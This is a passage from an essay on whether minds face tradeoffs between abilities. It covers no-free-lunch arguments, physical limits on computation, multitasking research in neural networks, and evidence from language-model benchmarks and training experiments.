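where the sum covers every environment that a computer could simulate. An environment that takes ten more bits to describe counts for 1/1,024 as much. Legg and Hutter could not give all environments equal weight, because there are infinitely many.

They favour simple environments because of Occam's razor, the principle of preferring the simplest explanation that fits the evidence. Given the sequence 2, 4, 6, 8, most people expect 10. The formula 2k⁴ − 20k³ + 70k² − 98k + 48 also fits those four numbers, but it gives 58 next.

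Even the agent with the highest possible score would not be best at everything. Suppose one environment gives full reward for moving left first and none for moving right first, and another does the reverse. An agent that can't tell at the start which environment it is in can't be sure of succeeding in both, and no amount of computing power changes that. But one agent could still be better than another in nearly every environment that matters.

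The measure is hard to use as a practical test because, as Legg and Veness (2011) say in *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure*, one can compute it only in the limit. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) welcomes the attempt to define intelligence by performance in many environments but rejects the appeal to Occam's razor. There is indeed no proof that the world favours simple explanations, and any argument from the past assumes that the past is a guide to the future. But this objection doesn't help someone who infers from the history of life that generally capable minds are impossible. That person also relies on the past as a guide, which works only if some possible worlds deserve more weight than others.

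### Hoel's broader principle

Hoel accepts most of this. He concedes that the theorems cover all possibilities without weighting them by likelihood, and says he doesn't want to rely directly on the mathematics. He sees the theorems as one example of a wider principle that in evolution, learning and engineering, adapting a system to one task makes it worse at others.

Hoel's main support is a comparison with organisms. A creature fitter in every environment than the fittest creature now living there would have to withstand more heat than the bacteria around deep-sea vents, reproduce faster than any microbe and hunt better than a pack of orcas. We can define such a creature, but nobody could build it. Hoel thinks superintelligence is similar. He argues that no single brain or network could play perfect Go, instantly find two matching pixels in the noise on a television screen, tell a funny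 story, bluff at poker, factor enormous numbers and plan world domination.

Hoel says that the principle applies more strongly as likelihood spreads over more diverse environments. The example with eight functions partly supports this, because the copier's advantage disappears as the weights become equal. But diverse problems can still have patterns. Clicks, airline delays and photographs have little in common on the surface, yet the same kind of network learns about all of them. The disagreement is therefore about how much structure real problems share, and the evidence from Goldblum and colleagues suggests that they share a lot.

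The comparison with organisms also sets a higher standard than superintelligence requires. Hoel's impossible creature has to beat every specialist in the specialist's own habitat, while a superintelligence, which he defines as something that would make humans seem like children or ants, only has to beat humans. It could lose to a dedicated Go program and still be far better than us at Go.

Bodies may also have more severe conflicts than minds. An animal can't weigh several tonnes and divide every 20 minutes, because it has only one body at a time. A mind can store a method for Go and another for poker and use whichever it needs. Storage and practice take resources, but that makes this at least partly a budget tradeoff. Even among organisms, improving in one environment doesn't always mean getting worse in others. If a mutation breaks a gene that an animal needs in every environment, repairing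 the gene helps it in all of them.

Kaura answers the comparison differently in *There are no free lunches, but organic lunches are super expensive*, arguing that human civilisation is a reasonable approximation of the creature that Hoel calls impossible. Single humans are not much use, but by working together people have settled almost every interesting part of the planet and extracted resources that no other animal can use. They didn't have to evolve a body suited to each place, because they could make coats, boats and furnaces.

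Hoel could reply that a civilisation is many coexisting specialists, as he predicts, rather than a single mind. Kaura answers that people are very bad at combining what they know, because they have to communicate in vague language and each brain repeats most of what the others contain. A machine could connect its parts much better and duplicate less. Whether to call the result one mind or a well-run group is partly a matter of wording, and would make little difference to anyone competing against it.

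Hoel's other evidence came from machines. Networks trained for one task were notoriously bad at others, and in a study of programs that play video games, none did well across all the games. That was a fair description of the field in 2017. When he republished the argument, Hoel noted that single agents could now do very well at several tasks without the switching between modules he had described, and that language systems had made massive progress. He now expects to see AI match humans' general abilities in his lifetime. He still thinks true superintelligence is impossible, but his principle doesn't explain why the limit should lie just above the human level.

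### Are humans general?

A similar dispute broke out in December 2025 between Yann LeCun, a Turing Award winner who was then leaving Meta, and Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind. According to The Decoder's *Yann LeCun calls general intelligence "complete BS"*, LeCun said on a podcast that there is no such thing as general intelligence. He argued that people use the term for human-level intelligence, but humans are specialised and only seem general to themselves. His example was chess, where "we suck" because we lack the memory to search many possible moves.

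Hassabis replied on X that LeCun was confusing general intelligence with universal intelligence. He conceded the no-free-lunch point that any finite system must specialise to some degree in the kinds of problem it learns from. But he argued that a general system can in theory learn anything computable given enough time, memory and data, and that brains and large AI models both come close to this. He also found it amazing that brains that evolved for hunting and gathering could invent chess.

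They were using different standards. By LeCun's standard, humans are plainly not general. A completely random rule with 49 yes-or-no inputs takes 2⁴⁹ bits to write down, or about 70 terabytes, which is more than Zheng and Meister's upper estimate of what the brain's synapses can store. Even a machine with a billion times as much storage could handle only about 30 more inputs. No possible machine is general by this standard, so we can't use humans' failure to meet it to judge how far a machine could surpass them.

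Hassabis's standard, by contrast, is too easy to meet. With unlimited memory and time, an ordinary home computer could carry out any computation, but that wouldn't make it intelligent. Being able to run any program also doesn't mean being able to find the right one from limited evidence, which is the task the no-free-lunch theorems apply to.

LeCun and three colleagues replied in February 2026 with *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (Goldfeder, Wyder et al., 2026). They deny that humans are general in either sense. Even if brains could in principle compute anything, they write, our finite memory, time and attention let us handle only a small fraction of the possible problems, and we feel general because we don't notice our blind spots.

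Goldfeder and colleagues also cite Wolpert and Macready against any definition of artificial general intelligence that includes every computable task. They argue that a finite supply of energy, spread over infinitely many tasks, leaves almost none for each. This is a reasonable argument, but it is different from the theorem, which doesn't involve energy and would hold even for a learner with unlimited computing power. The argument also depends on each task needing its own share of energy, while learning one task often helps with another. Goldfeder and colleagues acknowledge this, but add that tasks can interfere with each other when they compete for space in a network.

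They reject Legg and Hutter's definition on similar grounds, saying it demands strong ability in every computable environment. It doesn't seem to demand that. The weights in the formula add up to a finite total, so some finite set of environments accounts for 99 percent of it. That set might be enormous, but an agent could get a high score by doing well in those environments without being good at everything.

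Goldfeder and colleagues want AI research to aim for what they call superhuman adaptable intelligence, which could adapt to exceed humans at any task humans can do and learn useful tasks that humans can't. They think this goal is potentially achievable, and propose measuring progress by how quickly a system picks up new skills. Their argument that humans are specialised supports the goal. They point out that Magnus Carlsen may be the best human chess player of all time, yet it is no longer hard to write a program that plays far better. If the best human performance in a field can be that far from the limit, Kelly has less reason to suggest that people may already be near the maximum of intelligence.

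They doubt that one system should do everything at once. They would rather have one AI for predicting how proteins fold and another for doing laundry, unless a single system contains specialised parts and sends each task to the right one. A system that did this well would look like a generalist from the outside. Goldblum and colleagues found that an automatic procedure can make this kind of selection by testing many learning methods on held-back data and keeping the best one, and that it loses little accuracy by choosing among so many.

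## Which tradeoffs would bind any mind with finite resources?

Every mind anyone could build has limited time, memory and energy. Some tradeoffs follow from those limits alone, so they would affect a machine as well as a brain. But hardly any of them is specifically between mathematical ability and charisma.

### Speed and accuracy

Most decisions rely on clues that are sometimes wrong, and gathering more clues takes time. Suppose a question has two possible answers, and each independent clue points to the right one 60 percent of the time. A mind that goes with the majority of its clues will be right 60 percent of the time with one clue, 68 percent with five, 85 percent with 25 and 98 percent with 101. If each clue takes equally long to gather, going from 85 to 98 percent takes about three times as long as reaching 85 percent.

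The tradeoff between speed and accuracy is a budget tradeoff in which the resource is time. If a machine processes clues 200 times as fast as a person, it can use 101 of them before the person finishes the first, so it can be both faster and more accurate. But speed doesn't help if the clues arrive slowly, as when someone trying to charm a hesitant stranger has to wait for the stranger's next sentence. Mathematics and charisma both benefit from more time to think, although a conversation usually allows less of it than a proof.

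### Size and delay

A larger mind can hold more, but signals take longer to cross it. Sandberg (1999), in *The Physics of Information Processing Superobjects*, measures the problem with the ratio

S = length / (signal speed × time per step).

S is roughly the number of steps that one part of a mind could complete in the time a signal takes to arrive from the other side. For the human brain, Sandberg uses a length of 0.1 metres, a signal speed of 100 metres a second and a step of one thousandth of a second, which makes S about 1.

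No signal can travel faster than light, which covers about 300,000 kilometres a second. The table shows how this limit affects machines of three sizes whose processors complete one step per nanosecond (a billionth of a second).

| Size of machine | Width | Time for light to cross | Steps per crossing (S) | Most round trips per second |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brain | 15 centimetres | 0.5 nanoseconds | 0.5 | 1 billion |
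| Data centre | 300 metres | 1 microsecond | 1,000 | 500,000 |
| Planet | 12,000 kilometres | 40 milliseconds | 40 million | 12.5 |

Sandberg calculates in a later blog post, *Just how efficient can a Jupiter brain be?*, that the planet-sized machine would have to slow its processors to 25 steps a second to bring S back down to 1. The conflict is structural because adding hardware increases what the machine can hold but also lengthens the delays. Packing the hardware more densely helps only until it reaches physical limits on density and heat.

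The human mind as a whole, however, takes hundreds of milliseconds to act, so Sandberg estimates that a human-like mind running at normal speed could be up to 30,000 kilometres wide before signal delays slowed it down. A larger mind could work as a hierarchy, in which small, fast parts do most of the processing and larger, slower systems contribute when needed. He thinks human brains already work this way, and that this lets people react quickly.

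People typically leave about a fifth of a second between turns in a conversation, which is enough time for the planet-sized machine to send a signal across its full width and back twice. It could also use one small part for the conversation and the rest for a proof, so its size would not force it to choose between charm and mathematics.

### The energy cost of erasing a bit

When a computer resets a memory cell to 0, whatever the cell held before, two possible states become one. The laws of thermodynamics allow this loss of disorder only if disorder increases somewhere else, so the computer has to give off heat. The minimum energy for each erased bit is

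E = kT ln 2,

where k is Boltzmann's constant and T is the temperature in kelvins. At room temperature this is about 2.9 × 10⁻²¹ joules, and at 3 kelvins it is a hundredth of that.

At room temperature, the brain's 20 watts would be enough to erase at most about 7 × 10²¹ bits a second. An H100 chip uses about 240 million times the minimum energy for erasing one bit on each operation. An operation can erase many bits, so the comparison is loose, but today's chips are still far from this limit.

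Erasing bits takes energy, and every ability that erases them draws on the same supply, so energy used for one ability is unavailable to the others. A machine could save some of this energy with reversible computing, which erases nothing because it keeps enough information to run each step backwards. This takes extra memory and somewhat more time. It can't save all the energy, because correcting errors has to turn several faulty states into the same correct one, which is irreversible.

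Heat can also make speed compete with the total amount of computation. *Just how efficient can a Jupiter brain be?* considers a machine in space that cools only by radiating heat from its surface. In one design, slowing the machine to 3 percent of full speed cuts the heat from each cubic metre by a factor of 1,000. The machine can then grow from a radius of 470 metres to 470 kilometres and do about 30 million times as much computation per second in total. The larger machine would suit a very large calculation better than a conversation, but its owner could also build a small, fast machine.

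### Old knowledge, new knowledge and exploration

A mind that learns from experience has to decide how much weight to give to new evidence. Suppose it is estimating how well a friend takes teasing, and after each joke it updates the estimate by the rule

new estimate = (1 − a) × old estimate + a × latest reaction.

If the friend's sense of humour suddenly changes, a mind with a = 0.1 will correct half of its error after about seven jokes, while a mind with a = 0.01 will need 69. But the faster learner's estimate also fluctuates about three times as much when only the friend's mood has changed. This conflict is structural, because raising a makes a mind both quicker to learn and easier to mislead. With more memory, the mind could keep both estimates, or a record of every reaction, and work out later which changes were real.

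Neural networks have a more severe version of this problem called catastrophic interference, in which learning a new task overwrites parameters that an old task needs. A network that learned mathematics and then charisma, for example, could lose some of its mathematical ability. Developers could prevent much of the damage by mixing old examples with the new ones, which takes more training time. In 2016, Andrei Rusu and colleagues at DeepMind instead froze a network's parameters after each task and added new ones for the next. Their network kept its old skills but grew with every task.

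A mind that acts also has to choose between exploiting the best option it knows and exploring others. Suppose you rate a familiar restaurant 7 out of 10, and a new one is equally likely to deserve a 4 or a 9. If you have only one evening in town, the familiar restaurant is better by half a point on average. Over 100 evenings, trying the new one once and then sticking with whichever is better gives an expected total of 798.5 points, compared with 700 if you never try it.

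One person can't eat at a familiar restaurant and a new one at the same time, so on any given evening exploring and exploiting conflict. Twenty copies of a program could try 20 options at once and share the results, but they would use 20 times the resources. A mind faces the same choice in mathematics when it considers a new method of proof, and in conversation when it considers a new joke. These choices are separate, so they don't make a mind that is better at mathematics worse at conversation.

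### Problems that are hard for every mind

A commenter on Kaura's essay *There are no free lunches, but organic lunches are super expensive* raised a different kind of limit. Some problems have a proven minimum number of steps that no mind can get below, however clever. The commenter's example was sorting a list. If the only way to sort n items is to compare them two at a time, each comparison can at best halve the number of possible orders. The n items start with n! possible orders, so sorting them takes at least log₂(n!) comparisons in the worst case. That is 7 for five items and about 18.5 million for a million items.

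Such proofs apply only to the methods they cover. A clerk who drops forms into pigeonholes by date doesn't compare them in pairs, and can sort a large pile with fewer steps than the formula requires.

Planning can be much harder than sorting. Goldfeder and colleagues cite results showing that standard planning problems are intractable in the worst case. For example, a plan with two choices at each of 100 steps has about 10³⁰ versions. Checking them all at 10¹⁸ a second would take about 40,000 years, and a computer 1,000 times as fast could handle only ten more steps in the same time. Most computer scientists believe that no method avoids this sort of growth in the hardest cases, though nobody has proved it.

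These limits, like the difficulty of guessing a password, apply equally to every mind, so they are not tradeoffs between abilities. Goldfeder and colleagues acknowledge that planning is often possible in practice, because a specialised agent can use the structure of its problems. But a generalist that recognised the same structure could use the same shortcut. Prediction can also become exponentially harder as a mind looks further ahead, but Sotala argues in *How Feasible Is the Rapid Development of Artificial Superintelligence?* that this doesn't mean humans are close to the limit.

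### Sharing knowledge between tasks

For a mind with many abilities, the most relevant tradeoff is between learning tasks quickly and performing several at once. Sebastian Musslick, Jonathan Cohen and colleagues, mostly at Princeton, have studied this tradeoff in neural networks. A network learns faster if its tasks share representations, the patterns of internal activity that stand for things in the world. But sharing can make the tasks interfere with each other when the network performs them at the same time.

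Ravi, Musslick and colleagues (2020), in *Navigating the Trade-Off between Multi-Task Learning and Learning to Multitask*, studied a simulated drone over an ocean with whales, dolphins, orcas and boats. The drone has two inputs, a GPS location and a camera image. It also has two outputs, a position in the image and a type of object. This makes four tasks:

1. From the GPS location, give the position.
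2. From the GPS location, name the object that experience suggests will be there.
3. From the image, give the position of the object.
4. From the image, name the object.

A very simple version of the network shows the conflict. The position output is +1 for "left" and −1 for "right", and the object output is +1 for "whale" and −1 for "boat". Suppose the GPS location is on the left, where there are usually boats, but the camera shows a whale on the right. The correct answers to the four tasks are then +1, −1, −1 and +1.

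In the shared network, one group of internal units handles the GPS location for tasks 1 and 2, and another handles the image for tasks 3 and 4. To perform a task, the network switches on the group for that task's input and opens that task's output. An open output adds up the signals from every group that is on. In the separate network, each task has its own group, which is connected only to that task's output.

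| Tasks switched on | Shared network: position, object | Separate network: position, object |
|---|---|---|
| Task 1 | +1, closed | +1, closed |
| Task 4 | closed, +1 | closed, +1 |
| Tasks 1 and 4 | 0, 0 | +1, +1 |

When the shared network is given tasks 1 and 4 together, both groups are on and both outputs are open, so it also performs tasks 2 and 3, whose answers cancel out the right ones. This interference comes from the network's versatility. If the network had never learned tasks 2 and 3, the connections for them wouldn't exist and it could do tasks 1 and 4 together.

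The separate network avoids interference but takes longer to learn. Suppose a group needs 1,000 examples to learn to interpret its input and another 100 to learn each connection to an output. The shared network needs 2 × 1,000 + 4 × 100 = 2,400 examples, and the separate one needs 4 × 1,000 + 4 × 100 = 4,400. With ten inputs, ten outputs and all 100 possible tasks, the shared network needs 20,000 examples and the separate one needs 110,000.

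Ravi and colleagues found the same pattern in a deeper network that learned from images. When they made the tasks share more of the network's internal units, it learned faster but made more mistakes doing two tasks at once. It made some mistakes even when the tasks shared no units. When they had the network do two tasks at once for up to 90 percent of training, its representations became more separate and it learned more slowly.

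Whether shared or separate networks are better depends on the penalty for doing tasks one after another. Ravi and colleagues divide the reward for doing so by 1 + c, where c is the penalty for the delay. If c is 0.25, a shared network that is right 90 percent of the time earns 0.72. A separate network avoids this penalty, so it earns 0.60 while it is still learning and right only 60 percent of the time, and 0.90 once it reaches 90 percent. A mind that will use its skills for a long time therefore has more reason to keep them separate. Yet Sagiv, Musslick and colleagues (2020), in *Efficiency of learning vs. processing*, found that an ideal reward-maximising agent would often choose faster learning and accept worse multitasking in the long run. People's difficulty in doing two things at once might therefore result from a worthwhile tradeoff rather than a design flaw.

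Even a very large network may be unable to do all its tasks at once. *A Graph-Theoretic Approach to Multitasking* (2016) treats tasks as lines connecting inputs to outputs, and suggests that a network's ability to multitask should fall as each input connects to more outputs. In *Universal limits to parallel processing capability of network architectures*, Petri, Musslick and colleagues (2017) tested a similar model on 480 small networks that had learned between 4 and 30 tasks. In their model, two tasks conflict if they share an input or an output, or if a third task connects the input of one to the output of the other. This rule predicted almost perfectly how many tasks each network could do at once while staying at least 90 percent accurate.

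Petri and colleagues then calculated that the largest possible number of simultaneous tasks grows in proportion to the network's size, but only if someone can choose tasks that don't conflict. If circumstances determine the tasks, the expected number grows much more slowly. Similarly, 100 people could all be on the phone at once if someone arranged them in 50 pairs, but if they called each other at random, many would find the line busy.

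Petri and colleagues conclude that a larger network doesn't relax the tradeoff, which makes the conflict structural. But their model treats interference as all or nothing, when real interference comes in degrees. It also covers only a single network. Ravi and colleagues point out that several copies of a trained network could each do a different task. The copies would learn quickly by sharing and then work without interference, but the memory and computation needed would grow with the number of tasks.

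This research gives little support to the stereotype that mathematicians lack charm. Like the studies that scanned the brains of people solving social and physical problems, it concerns doing two things at once, not being good at both. If mathematics and charisma share representations, such as an understanding of language, learning one should make the other easier to learn.

### Would a specialist beat a generalist?

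Kelly, Hoel, and Goldfeder and colleagues argue that specialists have an advantage over generalists. Hoel, in his newsletter The Intrinsic Perspective, adds that specialists would outcompete even a fairly good general intelligence by giving up some abilities to maximise others. He saw this happening in 2017, when narrow AI systems were taking over work from people, whom he described as "the generalists who are being replaced."

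Goldfeder and colleagues would use separate AIs for tasks as different as studying proteins and doing laundry. Their main example of successful specialisation is AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's system for predicting the shapes of proteins, which made large gains with a design and training specific to that task.

Part of the argument is true by definition. A generalist can't beat the best protein-folding system that could be built with the same budget, because the generalist is one of the systems that could be built with that budget. But it could tie with the best one. For the generalist to lose, its ability to do other tasks, such as laundry, has to interfere with protein folding in some way.

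Goldfeder and colleagues describe negative transfer, in which training a system on one task makes it worse at another, either because the tasks compete for space in the network or because they push its parameters in opposite directions. Competition for space is a budget tradeoff, and a larger network can relieve it. Opposite pushes on the same parameters are a structural conflict, and resolving it requires separate parameters or a way to tell the tasks apart.

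The generalist's disadvantage shrinks when tasks have a lot in common. Suppose reaching a certain standard in any one task takes 100 units of resources, 60 of which go to knowledge that every task needs. A generalist can reach that standard in two tasks with 60 + 2 × 40 = 140 units, while two specialists need 200 between them. For 100 tasks, the generalist needs 4,060 units and the specialists need 10,000. A comparison at "equal resources" therefore depends on whether each specialist gets as much as the generalist or all the specialists share that amount. A specialist with 4,060 units would beat the generalist at its one task, but 100 specialists sharing 4,060 units would have about 41 each, less than the 60 needed for the common knowledge.

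Folding proteins and folding laundry may have little in common. Mathematics and charisma probably share more, because both use language, memory and some grasp of what follows from what. Explaining a proof well also requires a sense of what the listener already knows.

Specialists and generalists also rarely have equal resources. A company that sells one system for 100 tasks can put the income from all of them into improving it, while the maker of a specialist has income from only one market. A generalist can also learn knowledge that fields share from those with plenty of data and use it in those with little. Goldfeder and colleagues agree that methods that make good use of more computing power tend to beat those based on human knowledge of a field. They still expect a system to gain from focusing on proteins, and it probably would with as much computing power as the generalist.

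A generalist can also build specialists or use existing ones. A generalist that can run AlphaFold can predict protein shapes as well as AlphaFold does. Kaura argues in *There are no free lunches, but organic lunches are super expensive* that specialists will stop being effective competitors once a generalist can make better use of their results than people can. People might not know which specialists they need to counter a generalist's plans.

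This is close to the exception that Goldfeder and colleagues make for systems with specialised parts. They recommend building the strongest possible specialists and combining them where necessary. The remaining disagreement is mostly about how to build a capable system rather than how capable it could be. A commenter on Kaura's essay suggested that if minds must consist of many specialised parts, AI will improve gradually, one part at a time, and there will be many different designs. That would affect how quickly machines surpass people but wouldn't limit what they could eventually do.

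### Ways round a tradeoff

Machines can avoid many structural conflicts by using more resources, which people can't do or can do only slowly. One method is routing, in which a network sends each input to some of its parts and leaves the others idle. Mixtral 8x7B, a language model that the French company Mistral AI released in 2023, has about 47 billion parameters but uses only about 13 billion of them for each token. Tasks that use different parts interfere less with each other, but the computer has to keep all 47 billion parameters in memory, and each part learns from only some of the examples. The parts also needn't match human categories, as Mixtral's developers found no obvious division by topic.

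A machine can also switch its settings to suit the task. A reader of The Intrinsic Perspective replied to Hoel that an AI could temporarily change its own architecture, because software is more flexible than hardware.

Switching takes time, though, and the machine has to recognise which setting it needs. In the earlier example, maths equals p and charisma equals 1 − p. If the machine alternates between the two tasks every ten seconds and loads a new 60-gigabyte model each time at 10 gigabytes a second, it loses six of every ten seconds and averages 0.4 on each task, which is worse than leaving p at 0.5. If it loads only a 0.6-gigabyte set of adjustments, it loses 0.06 seconds and averages 0.994. But even instant switching doesn't help with a task that needs both settings at once.

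Two copies with different settings could work on such a task together. The owner would need twice the hardware and energy, and the copies would have to spend time sharing what they found. Extra copies also can't speed up steps that have to happen in order. If such steps make up a tenth of a job and the copies divide the rest perfectly, n copies finish the job 1/(0.1 + 0.9/n) times as fast as one. Ten copies are 5.3 times as fast, a thousand are 9.9 times, and no number of copies can reach ten times.

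People use tools such as calculators to get around some of their limits, but they have to type the question and read the answer. A program can send another program a million numbers in a fraction of a second, so it can leave arithmetic or protein folding to a specialized program instead of storing those skills itself. The other program still uses computation, and the first program has to wait for the result and needs a way to tell when the result is reliable. If each call to a tool is right 95 percent of the time and a job needs 20 independent calls, all 20 will be right only 36 percent of the time. Checking the results improves those odds but takes more time and computation.

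## Do the abilities of AI models rise together or compete?

Language models offer evidence that is hard to get from people. Researchers can give hundreds of models the same tests and see whether those that do well on one also do well on the others. With enough computing power, they can also train the same model in two different ways to see which abilities rise and which fall, an experiment that is impossible with a person.

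### One common factor

To find out whether abilities rise together, researchers make a table with a row for each model and a column for each benchmark, which is a standard set of test questions. They put the columns on the same scale and look for the weighted sum of scores that accounts for as much of the variation among models as possible. This sum is the first principal component. If there are n benchmarks and every pair correlates at r, it explains a share of the variation equal to

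(1 + (n − 1)r) / n.

The first component explains 20 percent of the variance in scores if the five benchmarks are unrelated, and 76 percent if every pair correlates at 0.7. The second component explains as much of the remaining variance as possible.

In 2024 David Ilić and Gilles Gignac analysed the scores of 591 models on 12 tests. One general factor explained about 66 percent of the variation, more than the general factor usually explains in people. In the same year Yangjun Ruan and colleagues found that the first component explained about 80 percent of the variation on a set of common benchmarks, and the first three about 97 percent. An earlier study by Ryan Burnell and colleagues found three separate factors: reasoning, comprehension and language modelling. The *ADELE technical blog* attributes such conflicts partly to test collections that don't cover all the relevant abilities.

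The research organisation Epoch AI reports a median rank correlation of 0.73 between pairs of benchmarks. The median is 0.79 for pairs in the same category, such as coding, and 0.68 for pairs in different categories. Epoch also publishes an index that combines 39 benchmarks into a single capability score. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) explains the method, which places each model's capability and each benchmark's difficulty on one scale.

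In 2025 Epoch AI looked for anything that this single score misses. *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* reports that the first component explained about half of the variation, and every benchmark had a positive weight in it. The second component had borderline statistical significance. It gave positive weights to tasks in which a model has to act over many steps, such as doing office work in a simulated company, operating a desktop computer or running a factory in a video game. It gave negative weights to understanding videos, predicting physical events from pictures, and research-level mathematics. Epoch named this component "Claudiness" because the five models that scored highest on it were all versions of Anthropic's Claude, while the five lowest were all from OpenAI.

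The method itself partly produces the contrast in Claudiness between computer tasks and hard mathematics. Each component must be unrelated to the ones before it, so if the first has only positive weights, the second must have both positive and negative ones. A high Claudiness score therefore means that a model is better at computer tasks, and worse at hard mathematics, than its general level would predict. It doesn't show that Anthropic had to give up mathematical ability to improve at computer tasks. Epoch attributes the pattern to Anthropic's focus on models that write software by themselves.

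Studies from 2026 also find a strong common factor. Haznitrama, Ardi and Oh (2026), in *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities*, found that one factor explained 75 percent of the variation among 156 models on ten benchmarks. Krakauer (2026), in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, found 90 percent for 19 models on five benchmarks of general knowledge, school arithmetic, competition mathematics, coding and graduate-level science. *Benchmark Scores Are Pipeline-Dependent* (2026) reports 95 percent on 23 cybersecurity tasks, but it covers only ten models and a single field.

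### Bigger budgets raise every score

The main objection to treating this as evidence against tradeoffs is that AI models have very unequal budgets. They differ in size, in the amount and quality of their data, and in their developers' training effort. Since 2017, the computing power used to train the largest models has grown tenfold about every 1.2 years, so if two leading models were released three years apart, the later one may have used about 300 times as much. Differences in budget can hide competition between abilities even among people, whose budgets differ far less than those of models.

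Kearns (2026), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, tested part of this objection on 4,395 openly available models and 19 kinds of task, such as detecting sarcasm and keeping track of shuffled objects. The average correlation between tasks was 0.64. After Kearns controlled for the number of parameters in each model, it fell to 0.48, and a few pairs of tasks became slightly negatively correlated. So size explains some of the common factor but not all. The remaining correlation could come from differences in data and training, which Kearns didn't control for.

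Kearns goes further and argues that the dominant factor in earlier studies is mostly a stand-in for size. In the thesis, a single factor dominates a standard analysis of the raw scores, but it splits into two large factors and a smaller one in Kearns's preferred model. Almost the same split appears in a version that rescales the scores but leaves out size. The rescaling seems to cause the split, so the split is weak evidence about the role of size.

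Krakauer tried to remove the effect of progress over time by subtracting from each model's score the score expected for its release date. The first component still explained 77 percent of the variation, and all ten pairs of benchmarks remained positively correlated. Even the weakest pair, school arithmetic and graduate-level science, correlated at 0.47, so among models from the same period, those better at one were usually better at the other. Like the positive correlations among people, this counts against the picture of linked sliders, but it leaves open whether the abilities compete inside a single model.

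Krakauer also found apparent signs of competition after removing the first component. Seven of the ten correlations were negative, and the average was −0.24. That average is not evidence of a tradeoff, because removing a component that weights all five tests almost equally is much like subtracting each model's average score, which by itself makes five equally variable tests correlate at −0.25 on average.

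Within that average, scores on competition mathematics and graduate-level science were positively correlated, as were scores on coding and school arithmetic, while school arithmetic and graduate-level science correlated at −0.80. Krakauer thinks some of these divisions reflect real differences in how the models compute, but difficulty is a simpler explanation. Models improved at the easier tests first and then had little room left to improve, while their scores on the harder tests kept rising. That would separate easy tests from hard ones even if performance on all of them depended on a single ability. Krakauer also reports that the common factor weakened to 64 percent among the newest models, but that figure comes from only four models.

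Benchmarks can also miss abilities altogether. *The Evaluation Blind Spot* (2026) points out that an ability can't appear as a separate factor if no test measures it or if the models barely differ in it. *JE-IRT* (2025) used a different method, which learns each model's position in a space with many dimensions, and found that the differences among models were spread over many of them. But the effective number of dimensions grew with the number the method allowed, so this result may partly reflect the method.

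Epoch AI describes two possible worlds that would produce similar benchmark scores. In a "deep" world, one underlying ability governs performance on seemingly unrelated tasks, so improving it improves everything. In a "contingent" world, developers have to work on each ability separately, and they work on all of them because customers want models that can do many things. Epoch takes Claudiness as slight evidence for the contingent world, since extra work on computer tasks didn't make Claude exceptional at advanced mathematics.

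Epoch suggests testing models on something unusual that their developers haven't trained them for. Haznitrama and colleagues came close to this by giving models picture puzzles in which one has to infer a pattern and choose the missing piece, a standard test of reasoning in people. The models' scores had almost no correlation (0.09) with their average on ordinary benchmarks. The study tested only ten models in detail, and the puzzles came from a public dataset, but the result is what one would expect if some abilities improve only when someone works on them. In a contingent world, abilities compete for the developer's money, data and staff even if they don't interfere with each other inside the network.

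### Training a model on mathematics

Experiments that change the training of one model avoid unequal budgets. In *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?*, Huan, Li and colleagues (2025) started with a 14-billion-parameter version of Alibaba's Qwen3 model. It had not yet been trained to act as an assistant. They trained copies of it on the same mathematics problems in different ways.

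One copy learned to reproduce worked solutions word by word, a method called supervised fine-tuning. A larger model had written the solutions, and the researchers kept only those that reached the right answer. Another copy learned by reinforcement learning, in which it wrote its own solutions and became more likely to repeat whatever had led to a correct answer. The table shows average scores on groups of four benchmarks.

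| Version of the model | Mathematics | Other reasoning | Tasks that need little reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training on mathematics | 27.7 | 30.2 | 45.7 |
| After imitating worked solutions | 49.8 | 45.3 | 21.1 |
| After reinforcement learning | 53.8 | 51.0 | 53.2 |

The 51.0 is the average of the paper's four scores, though the paper gives it as 60.0. The "other reasoning" group includes science, coding and planning. The last group includes answering questions in a conversation, following instructions and recognising false statements.

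The copy that learned by reinforcement improved in all three groups and did better in each than the copy that learned by imitation. The imitator became much better at mathematics but lost more than half of its score on the last group, and its score for following instructions fell from 69.2 to 42.3. Those results alone would have been good evidence for the stereotype. The other copy's results show that the imitator was below its frontier and that its skill at mathematics did not require its losses in conversation.

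Huan and colleagues found a similar pattern when they compared more than 20 publicly available models that other developers had trained to reason. Most of the models that did well at mathematics had not transferred their gains to other fields, though those trained by reinforcement transferred them better than those trained by imitation. These models differ in many other ways, so the controlled experiment is stronger evidence.

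One plausible reason for the difference is that imitation pushes a model toward all of its teacher's habits of wording, including those irrelevant to getting the right answer. Reinforcement works on text that the model already tends to write, so it can leave more of the model unchanged. Consistent with this, reinforcement changed the model's next-word probabilities much less than imitation did, and on mathematics problems it changed the model's internal activity less than half as much. But on the tasks that need little reasoning, where the model trained by imitation lost the most, the two methods changed internal activity by almost the same amount (36.9 and 38.2 on the researchers' scale). The size of the internal change therefore doesn't explain the losses very well.

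The experiment used one model of one size, and none of the tests measured charm. Some of the gains may also have come from learning to answer in the expected format, since the original model scored only 10 percent on questions asked in a conversation. Still, training on the same mathematics problems improved or harmed the model's other abilities depending on the training method, which is hard to reconcile with a fixed conflict between mathematics and conversation.

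### Competition between languages, speech and text

Languages are a good test of competition for space in a network, because researchers can add them one at a time. In 2019 Alexis Conneau and colleagues at Facebook described a "curse of multilinguality". When they added languages to a model of fixed size, the languages with little data benefited at first, but eventually performance fell across the board. As the number of languages rose from 7 to 100, average accuracy on a sentence-inference test dropped from 71.8 to 67.7 percent. Larger models lost less, as one would expect if the languages were competing for space.

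In 2023 Armen Aghajanyan and colleagues at Meta measured how such competition changes with scale. They ran more than 250 experiments on seven types of data, including text, images, speech, computer code and molecules, with models of between 8 million and 30 billion parameters. They measured each model's loss, which is lower when it predicts data better. For two types of data, the loss of a model trained on both was roughly

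average of the two separate losses + A/N^α + B/D^β − C,

where N is the number of parameters, D is the amount of data, and the other letters are constants for that pair. C is the most that the two types can help each other. The terms with A and B measure competition, and both shrink as the model and its data grow. If α were 0.3, for example, a model 100 times as large would have a quarter of the competition that comes from limited size.

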